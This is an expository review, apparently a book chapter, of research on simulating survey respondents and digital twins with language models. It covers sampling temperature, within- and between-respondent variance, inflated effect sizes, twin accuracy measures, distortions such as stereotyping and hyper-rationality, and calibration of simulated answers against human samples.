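Variance splits between and within respondents just as it does between and within groups. The general rule is the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | respondent)] + Var(E[Y | respondent]).

The first term is how much a respondent wavers, on average, when asked the same question many times. The second is how much respondents' long-run averages differ from each other. Runs that use the same prompt and settings all have the same long-run average, so the second term is zero at any temperature.

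When the personas differ, temperature changes the size of both terms. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, half of the simulated respondents have a 60% chance of answering "yes" and the other half have a 40% chance. With "yes" scored as 1 and "no" as 0, the variances are:

| Temperature | Within respondents | Between respondents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.037 | 0.250 |
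| 1 | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.247 | 0.003 | 0.250 |

Raising the temperature makes the two groups more alike. The total spread is the same in every row, so a researcher who checks only that can't tell these simulations apart. Asking everyone the question a second time would reveal the difference, because the expected correlation between the two rounds is the between-respondent share of the total. That share is 1 at a temperature near zero but only 0.04 at a temperature of 1.

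If a researcher only wants to know how many people would say yes to one question, and the model's probabilities are accurate for each profile, one random answer per persona will give roughly the right total. Random answers are less suitable for studying how responses to several questions are related. A person who is more hostile to immigration than their profile suggests will probably also be more hostile to a related policy, but if the model answers each question in a separate prompt, the random part of one answer is unrelated to the random part of the next. Leaving earlier answers in the prompt links them, but not necessarily the way a person's answers are linked, as Miotto and colleagues found.

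### The "correct answer" effect

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) used GPT-3.5 to try to repeat 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known psychology studies with large human samples. They ran each survey about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, without persona prompts, and expected the randomness to provide enough variation to analyse.

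In six of the 14 studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste, politics and morality as if they had one right answer. For example, all 1,040 runs preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50, while people were almost evenly split. In the eight studies that the researchers could analyse, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings, while the people in Many Labs 2 reproduced four.

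Adding personas did not make the answers vary in the one case tested. In all 982 runs with randomly chosen demographic details, the model answered that it was wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. About 17% of the people in Many Labs 2 thought it was permissible.

Some of the uniform answers were also artifacts of the prompt. When asked about its politics, GPT-3.5 chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs. With the options in reverse order, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3%. Both were the last option listed. The supposed liberals and conservatives both gave right-leaning answers to the moral questions that followed, so the political label was a poor predictor of the other answers. Reversing the order changed three of the nine uniform answers that Park and colleagues tested this way.

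Anthis and colleagues suggest that the temperature of 1 may explain the effect. This is at most a partial explanation, because a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and they were already concentrated on one option. A higher temperature might have produced some political variety, but most answers would still have clustered around whichever option came last.

### Higher temperatures

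Later studies raised the temperature, and the results depended heavily on the model. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate the ability of the person in sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake", with "even" or "only" added. If only Mike can do it, Mike is probably a good baker. People gave the "only" sentences an average of 4.31 out of 5. Llama gave every one a 5 in all 20 runs at a temperature of 1, whichever of four response scales it used. In another test on some of the sentences, its answers hardly varied at any temperature from 0 to 2.

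Smaller models become more varied at higher temperatures, but this has a drawback. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave three models 490 cue words and asked for the first words that came to mind, 100 times per cue. They compared the first responses with those of about 100 people. Their typicality score measures how popular a model's responses are among people, in standard deviations above the average human response to the same cue.

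| Respondents | Temperature | Different responses per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At a temperature of 2, Mistral came close to human variety, but many of its responses were ones that few or no people had given. Qwen's responses varied too little. At a temperature of 1, it responded to "beach" with "sand" all 100 times, whereas 47% of people gave that response, and raising the temperature to 2 made little difference overall. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person. No setting reproduced both the variety of people's responses and their shared favourites. A researcher who matched only the number of different responses would therefore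 have accepted Mistral's unusual ones.

The largest test of settings, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), repeated nine published experiments on business decisions, in which people had played roles such as managers who order stock or bidders in an auction. Most of the 11 models reproduced many of the average effects, but the spread of their answers often didn't match that of people's answers. In four of the experiments, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance between Llama 3.3 70B's distribution of answers and the human one.

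Zhang and colleagues then ran Qwen2.5 32B at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4, with 16 combinations of sampling rules at each, for more than four million interactions. Higher temperatures generally brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one. Choosing the best temperature and sampling rules for each experiment reduced the distance between the two distributions by 12% to 76% compared with the default settings.

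These gains are less useful than they look. The share of simulations that produced usable numbers often fell sharply above a temperature of 1.5, and the comparison excluded the failures. The best temperature also varied between experiments, and finding it required the human answers that a simulation is supposed to replace. The researchers seem to have used the same human data to choose the settings and measure the improvement, so some of the gain may come from fitting that sample.

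Still, temperature may be able to supply some of the variation missing from these experiments. Participants made decisions over many rounds, and people change their minds between rounds. When Llama's written reasoning justified repeating the same action, the spread of its decisions tended to be further from that of human decisions. A higher temperature would break up that repetition. But people often change an order because the last one went badly, and a random draw doesn't depend on what happened in the last round.

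Low variation is common across simulation research. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, on subjects including markets, games and social networks. Fourteen of the studies compared the models with human data. All 14 checked the averages, but only nine looked at variation, and seven of those found less of it in the models than in people. The review doesn't isolate temperature, so we can't tell from it how much the temperature settings contributed.

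### How low variation inflates an effect

Psychologists often report the difference between two groups as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the averages / standard deviation within the groups.

Suppose two groups differ by half a scale point. If the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5, a medium-sized effect. If a model produces the same half-point difference with a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 5. If all the answers within each group are identical, the standard deviation is zero and d can't be calculated.

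*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14 studies from Many Labs 2 and four models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. At the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes were above 4, and the largest was 21.6. On a five-point scale, two averages can differ by at most 4 points, so an effect size of 21.6 would require a standard deviation below 0.19. Saynova and colleagues report that no human effect size in the project exceeded 2.0, although Park and colleagues list one original result at 2.5. Most effects became smaller as the temperature rose.

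An effect can also be inflated at a temperature of 1. In one of the studies that Park and colleagues repeated, participants judged an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat cost more. The effect size (d) was 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. We can't tell from d alone whether GPT-3.5 rated the gifts further apart or gave less varied answers. In Brousse and Radpour's study, the raw difference itself was too large, at 3.58 points for Llama and 2.20 for people. Researchers therefore need to report averages and standard deviations as well as d.

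Saynova and colleagues wanted to use the models to predict which findings would hold up when repeated with people, and temperature affected those predictions too. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.36 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.77 at 1. GPT-4o's rose from 0.50 to 0.67 at a temperature of 0.5, then fell to 0.36 at 1. In three cases, changing the temperature reversed the direction of a significant effect, and the reversed effect was also significant. Higher temperatures also produced fewer valid answers. At 1.5, Mistral and Qwen 2 7B gave enough to analyse only five of the 14 studies.

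Significance tests make the problem worse. If a researcher treats 1,000 runs of one prompt as 1,000 participants, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant, and the researcher can always add more runs. A significant result shows that the model responds differently to two prompts, not that a population of people would.

### Does a temperature of 1 mean anything?

Researchers disagree about whether a temperature of 1 is special. Rodriguez and colleagues use it as their reference point because it probably matches the setting used in training and so reflects the probabilities the model learned. According to Anthis and colleagues, Abdurahman and colleagues (2024) think that a temperature of 1 only shows how sure the model is of its answer, so temperature is not meaningful for comparisons with people. Anthis and colleagues accept that a model's probabilities don't directly represent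 human diversity, but they still advise researchers to test several temperatures.

Only a temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. If the model has been pretrained but not tuned further, those probabilities estimate how often each answer would follow the prompt in human text, although the people who write such text are not a representative sample. Instruction tuning changes the probabilities, and all three models in the word-association study had gone through it. So 1 is a sensible place to start, but there is no reason to expect answers at that setting to vary as people's do.

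### Choosing and reporting a setting

A temperature near zero removes most of the random noise, so it suits tests of prompt changes and comparisons between models, such as Meyer and colleagues' analysis of response bias. It is a poor choice for estimating how much people vary or calculating a standardised effect. The default temperature suits studies of how a model behaves in ordinary use, which is why Park and colleagues chose it.

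Running a model at random temperatures can show whether a result depends on the temperature, but it doesn't create a varied population. The runs differ mainly in how erratic they are. They can also seem to differ in opinion, because a high temperature pulls the average answer towards the middle of the options. If the three options in the first example are numbered 1 to 3, the average rises from 1.01 at a temperature of 0.5 to 1.41 at 2. A researcher might mistake the respondent at the higher temperature for a more moderate person, even though both respondents have the same prompt and underlying probabilities.

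The most careful approach is to choose the temperature that brings the model's spread closest to people's. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, did this for judgements about broken rules. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbances, and a blind man brings in a well-trained guide dog. People and models rated from 1 to 7 whether the person had broken the rule. For each model, the researchers tried ten temperatures and compared the standard deviations with the human ones in 16 versions of the cases. They then ran the full experiment at the best setting:

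| Respondents | Chosen temperature | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 0.57 |

The models still varied only about half to three fifths as much as people, although the difference was statistically significant only for Claude and GPT-4o. One likely reason is that a single temperature had to fit 16 different spreads. People agree about someone who walks in with a noisy dog but disagree about the guide dog, and a temperature high enough to match the disagreement may make answers about the noisy dog vary too much. The researchers also used only ten answers per case at each temperature, so their choice of temperature was uncertain.

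The chosen temperatures ranged from 0.4 to 1.8, which also shows that the same temperature has different effects in different models. Calibration is most useful for diagnosis. If the answers are still too uniform at the best temperature, the researcher knows that temperature wasn't the main cause.

Nunes and colleagues report that developers of reasoning models often advise against changing the temperature or don't offer the setting. For GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers varied the amount of reasoning instead. Answers at the lowest setting came closest to human variety but were still less varied than people's.

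A study that doesn't report its temperature is hard to check or build on. Rodriguez and colleagues had to generate new word associations because an earlier dataset didn't include the temperature and its creators didn't supply it when asked. Readers also need the sampling rules, the share of invalid answers and the number of different prompts, as opposed to the number of runs. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting variation alongside averages and, if the variation is too low, limiting conclusions to broad patterns in group behaviour.

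Anthis and colleagues suggest that a high temperature is better used to generate the simulated people than their answers. A model would first generate the general features of many people at a high temperature. The researcher would then keep each description fixed and have the model fill in the details and answer the questions at a lower one. The differences between people would last from one question to the next because they would be written into the prompt. They could still be unrealistic, since varied details can be the wrong ones, as in Chae and colleagues' randomly drawn profiles.

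## How close does a simulated person come to the real one?

A digital twin is a model that receives a real person's interview or survey answers and has to answer new questions as that person would. No set of answers captures a whole person, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) aims only for a twin close enough to the person to be useful. Published figures for closeness range from very high to very low, depending on what researchers measured and what the twin had to predict.

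### Interviews with 1,000 people

The best-known positive result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about topics ranging from their life stories to their views on policing, following a script written by sociologists. The researchers put each full transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate the person interviewed. The simulated people and the real ones then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and the real people answered them again two weeks later.

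The twins chose the same option as their human counterparts 68.85% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Relative accuracy is the first figure divided by the second:

relative accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

The division accounts for people changing their answers, which no twin could predict perfectly. It also means that a relative accuracy of 85% is not the same as getting 85% of the answers right. For comparison, random guessing would match 27% of the answers, a relative accuracy of about 33%. Twins given only age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71%, so the interview added 14 percentage points.

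Relative accuracy can exceed 1. Someone who randomly says "yes" to a question 80% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always said "yes" would match 80% of that person's answers, for a relative accuracy of 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68).

In late 2026, the researchers revised the paper, using Claude Opus 5.5 and removing 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions:

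| What the model received | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| (People's own answers two weeks later) | 79.5% |

Giving the model both interviews and survey answers closed about 65% of the gap between its accuracy with demographics alone and people's consistency in their own answers. Some of this gain came from looking up answers in the interviews, which stated the answer to about one survey question in ten. They also gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, it could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

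The gain disappeared in five economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the richest profiles missed people's choices by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have missed by 0.28. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the authors founded a company that sells such simulations.

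### Twin-2K-500

Because the interviews are private, other researchers can't easily check these results, so *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) offers a public dataset. In four sessions totalling about two and a half hours, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions on their personality, abilities, finances and preferences. GPT-4.1 mini received most of each person's answers and predicted the rest, which came from a pricing study and 16 experiments on biases. Its accuracy was 71.72%, compared with 81.72% for people repeating their own answers on a retest, which gives a relative accuracy of 88%.

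This looks slightly better than the interview result, but the measure is more generous. It gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%. Random answers scored 59.17%, which is already a relative accuracy of 72%. The twins' accuracy was 56% of the way from that of random answers to people's own consistency. The same calculation gives 77% for the 2024 interview twins.

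The twins reproduced only about half of the bias effects shown by the people they simulated. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct figure of 54, which left no room for anchoring. In another question, a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protects against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins.

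### Two ways to correlate the same answers

Park, Zou and colleagues' interview study also reported high correlations between twins and people, such as 0.78 for the Big Five traits. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found an average of only 0.20. They point out that the two figures measure different things, because the interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, while theirs correlated answers across people for each question.

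A simulated twin can match the pattern of one person's answers across questions without capturing how that person differs from others. Almost everyone agrees that friends should be honest and disagrees that it is fine to jump a queue, so a twin that gave the national average on each of 50 questions would follow the ups and downs in one woman's answers quite well. But if the twins of 1,000 people all gave the national average on the question about honesty, their answers would contain no information about who agrees more strongly than whom. To find out who is likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product, a researcher needs twins whose answers to the same question correlate with the real answers across people.

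Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the Twin-2K-500 data and six models to calculate correlations across questions and across people. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than for random answers.

### Nineteen new studies

The first tests of twins relied on published surveys and experiments, which might have been in the models' training data. Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. They compared 1,784 people with their GPT-4.1 twins on 164 outcomes, using the same partial-credit measure of accuracy.

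| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile (over 500 answers) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No profile | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full profile made the twins no more accurate than the demographic facts did, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might both answer 3, which is one point off in each case. Full-profile twins might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off in each case but puts the two people in the right order.

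The twins' average answers were also off by about a third of a human standard deviation on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error expected from surveying about ten people. They tried other temperatures and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was only 0.232.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors, the first of which they call insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full-profile twin's answers were 0.175 of the scale away from those of the same model with no profile, but 0.252 away from those of the person it was meant to represent.

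The second is stereotyping, because full-profile twins were even closer to demographic twins, at 0.132. These distances make the twins look worse than they are, because two answers from one model share that model's tendencies, while a person's answer also contains random variation. In the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, people differed from their own earlier answers by about 0.18 of the scale. If that also holds for the new questions, even an excellent twin might be no closer to the person than to the model without a profile. Full-profile and demographic twins were almost equally accurate, which is better evidence of stereotyping.

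The third distortion is that accuracy varies across groups. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Some of the advantage for moderates may come from how accuracy is measured, because a twin that avoids extreme answers will be closer to people who also avoid them.

The fourth is ideological bias. The twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring algorithms, and they found targeted advertising less intrusive. A company that used twins to test public reactions to a hiring algorithm would therefore get overly favourable results.

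The last is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to have perfect knowledge where people didn't, and they chose the normatively correct option more often. They showed no default effect (a tendency to keep whatever option is preselected) in a new experiment but a strong one in a classic experiment. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned the classic result.

In the 2026 revision of the interview study, giving the model a person's interview and survey answers reduced some of these distortions. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographics, its answers matched the ones it gave without a profile 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, those figures were 64% and 73%. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer profiles typically closed about half of the gap between the model and humans, but they did not reduce hyper-rationality.

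The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement, but how closely the profile relates to the new questions probably matters more. An interview about someone's life and opinions has more in common with a general social survey than with a reaction to a hiring algorithm. When Park, Zou and colleagues tested economic games, which are further from the interview's content, their richer profiles stopped helping too. Zhang and Ma also found that relevance mattered more than quantity. Twins given only the answers most closely related to the Big Five predicted people's Big Five answers almost as well as twins given everything. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the mega-study's public data would show how much the model matters.

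### Do twins' answers fit together as people's do?

Twins could get individual answers wrong and still be useful for studying how traits relate to one another. That would require the measurement invariance that Sühr and colleagues ask for. Zhang and Ma tested two levels of it on a Big Five questionnaire. The weaker level requires the items to form the same groups in twins as in people, and the stronger level also requires each item to have the same loading in both.

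The weaker condition held for Gemma 4 31B, which produced the five expected groups whatever profile it received, and for the other models with only some profiles. No model met the stronger condition. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often higher in the twins. An item such as "is talkative" may therefore be more closely tied to extraversion in a twin than in a person, which fits other studies' finding that simulated answers are too consistent. On a second questionnaire, the people's own answers didn't form five clean groups, so a mismatch with the theory isn't always a flaw in the twins.

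Zhang and Ma also corrected the twins' answers for each item's average error. This removed nearly all of the difference in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations across people. If every twin scores half a point too high on an item, subtracting half a point fixes the average but leaves the twins in the same order.

Their twins were also insensitive to time. In data collected during the COVID-19 pandemic, stating the date or describing current events in the prompt barely improved the predictions, although the models usually recognised the date and the events when asked. A twin built from last year's answers may therefore miss a change in public mood even if the prompt describes the cause.

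### Does training on human data help?

All these twins used general-purpose models. The developers of Centaur instead trained the model itself on human responses from psychological experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers tested it. They used participants and whole experiments left out of the training, and scored the model by the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the response the participant actually chose. They also had Centaur generate sequences of choices from its own earlier choices, which is a harder test because an early mistake can affect all the later choices.

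Centaur's developers concluded that it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. In later tests, however, Centaur missed many changes of meaning in the reworded moral scenarios, and it did worse than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for digital twins. They suggest that its older Llama base or their own prompt format may have been responsible, so training on human data may still be useful. But the result does show that predicting behaviour well in psychological experiments doesn't automatically make a model better at imitating a particular person.

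In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used data closer to the intended task. They collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 social science experiments and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them. They report that, after training, the model's predictions for entirely new studies were 36% better aligned with the distribution of people's answers. This is a real gain, but the model could still be wrong about which person would give which answer.

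Training can also help a model predict individuals' answers if the training data cover the tests it is scored on. Park, Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on their participants' interviews and answers. It matched 75.2% of the survey answers, compared with 72.8% for the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. But its training data included responses to the same tests the researchers scored it on, an advantage it wouldn't have with a new questionnaire. In the economic games, it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. When Toubia and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on data from 500 of their participants, its accuracy was 69.61%, slightly lower than without the training.

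How well a specialised model compares with general ones can depend on whether it was trained on similar surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026) compares a specialised model, small enough to run on a laptop, with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. It measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the simulated distribution to match the real one. On opinion surveys from families the specialised model had seen in training, all three models had an error of 6.1%. On new questions, all three had lower errors, but the specialised model no longer matched the Claude models, with an error of 4.7% compared with their 3.7% and 3.3%.

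### Matching people and correcting for error

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated answers in research. In the heuristic approach, researchers show that a model resembles people in some studies and then treat it as a replacement for people in related studies. In statistical calibration, they assume the model is wrong, measure its error on a human sample and correct for it.

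The heuristic approach can produce impressive figures. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real ones. Hullman and colleagues also describe a test on 156 published studies, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but found significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. A model that finds an effect nearly everywhere will reproduce most true effects, so a researcher who checks only those effects might trust it.

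According to the econometric work that Hullman and colleagues summarise, a model can directly replace human participants only if two conditions hold. The model must not have trained on the material in question, unless the researchers can define the full set of relevant scenarios and test a random sample of them. Its errors must also leave the quantity of interest unchanged, which a small average error doesn't guarantee. If a model overestimates donations by $5 for members of one party and underestimates them by $5 for members of another, its average error across equal groups is zero, but the difference between the parties is off by $10. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

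Calibration needs a sample of real people who answer the same questions as their simulated counterparts. Suppose 10,000 simulated respondents give an average rating of 4.2. A random 200 of them have real counterparts, who give an average of 3.6, while the simulations of those 200 people average 4.1. The simulations are 0.5 too high where the researcher can check them, so the corrected average for the whole population is

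4.2 − (4.1 − 3.6) = 3.7.

This estimate has no systematic bias even if the model is badly wrong, provided that the 200 people represent the same population as the 10,000 and that the model hasn't trained on their answers. It can still be imprecise, because the researcher has estimated the error of 0.5 from only 200 people. A more flexible version starts from the human average and decides how far to trust the simulations:

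estimate = 3.6 − λ(4.1 − 4.2).

With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the simulations and gets 3.6. With λ = 1, the result is 3.7, as before. To choose between them, let n be the number of real people, σ_H and σ_S the standard deviations of human and simulated answers, and r their correlation across people. With a very large number of simulated respondents, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_H² − 2λrσ_Hσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n.

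It is smallest when λ = rσ_H/σ_S, where it equals

σ_H²(1 − r²) / n.

An estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of σ_H²/n, and the best linear correction reduces that variance by a fraction r². At the mega-study's average correlation of 0.20, the variance falls by 4% and the confidence interval narrows by only 2%. The table shows how much the simulations would help at other correlations.

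| Correlation across people | Variance removed | 1,000 real people become worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 12% | 1,140 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 1,333 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 1,961 |

Simple subtraction, which sets λ to 1, can make the estimate less precise than using the 200 people alone. If r is 0.20 and the human and simulated answers are equally spread out, the variance is 60% higher. The best λ is then 0.2, which gives an estimate of 3.62 instead of 3.7. High correlations across questions don't help here, because the formula depends on the correlation across people.

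Published gains are consistent with this calculation. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones in a study of moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In two social surveys with 100 human respondents, the gain was up to 14%. Better models should increase these gains, but people's inconsistency limits how far.

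Even a small gain may be worthwhile if the simulations cost almost nothing. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. But full twins cost money, because researchers have to collect the profiles before the first simulation, and each Twin-2K-500 participant received $37. Researchers also have to redo the correction for every new question, since the error may differ between questions. Once they have recruited enough people to measure the error well, those people's responses may be enough to answer the question without simulations.

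### A test that other researchers can rerun

Twins are hard to compare across studies because each team uses its own questions, prompts and measures. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published study and its supplementary files into a Python program. The Show command presents information to participants, and the Ask command collects their answers. Ordinary code does everything else, such as assigning conditions or calculating a group's average between rounds. Because the procedure is separate from the participants, a researcher can change the model or the profile and keep the procedure the same.

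Twelve social scientists tried the tool on studies they knew well. Reconstructing each study took 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers spent about 20 minutes checking the result. The tool flagged 98 points for them to check in total. In a demonstration with an old anchoring experiment, it marked the anchor values it couldn't read in a scanned table as missing instead of inventing plausible numbers. Ask also has a setting that keeps a question out of the participant's memory, so a researcher can add a questionnaire without changing the behaviour that follows. Kocielnik and colleagues ran into the problem of questionnaires changing later behaviour.

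Liu and colleagues built the tool to help researchers understand and pilot studies, and they don't present its simulated results as evidence about people. But the same programs could serve as a shared test of digital twins. A team would write a new study as a program, run it twice with real people, two weeks apart, and keep the answers private. Other teams would submit twins with a full profile, demographics only and no profile. For every question, the organisers would report the correlation across people, the spread of the answers, the size of any experimental effect, and accuracy alongside the random and retest figures.

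The test would need new studies, because a program rebuilt from a famous paper would bring back the problem that Peng and colleagues found with the default effect. Later models could also learn the new human answers once these were public. The organisers could then change the scenario or the conditions in the program, recruit a new human sample, and keep the rest of the procedure the same.
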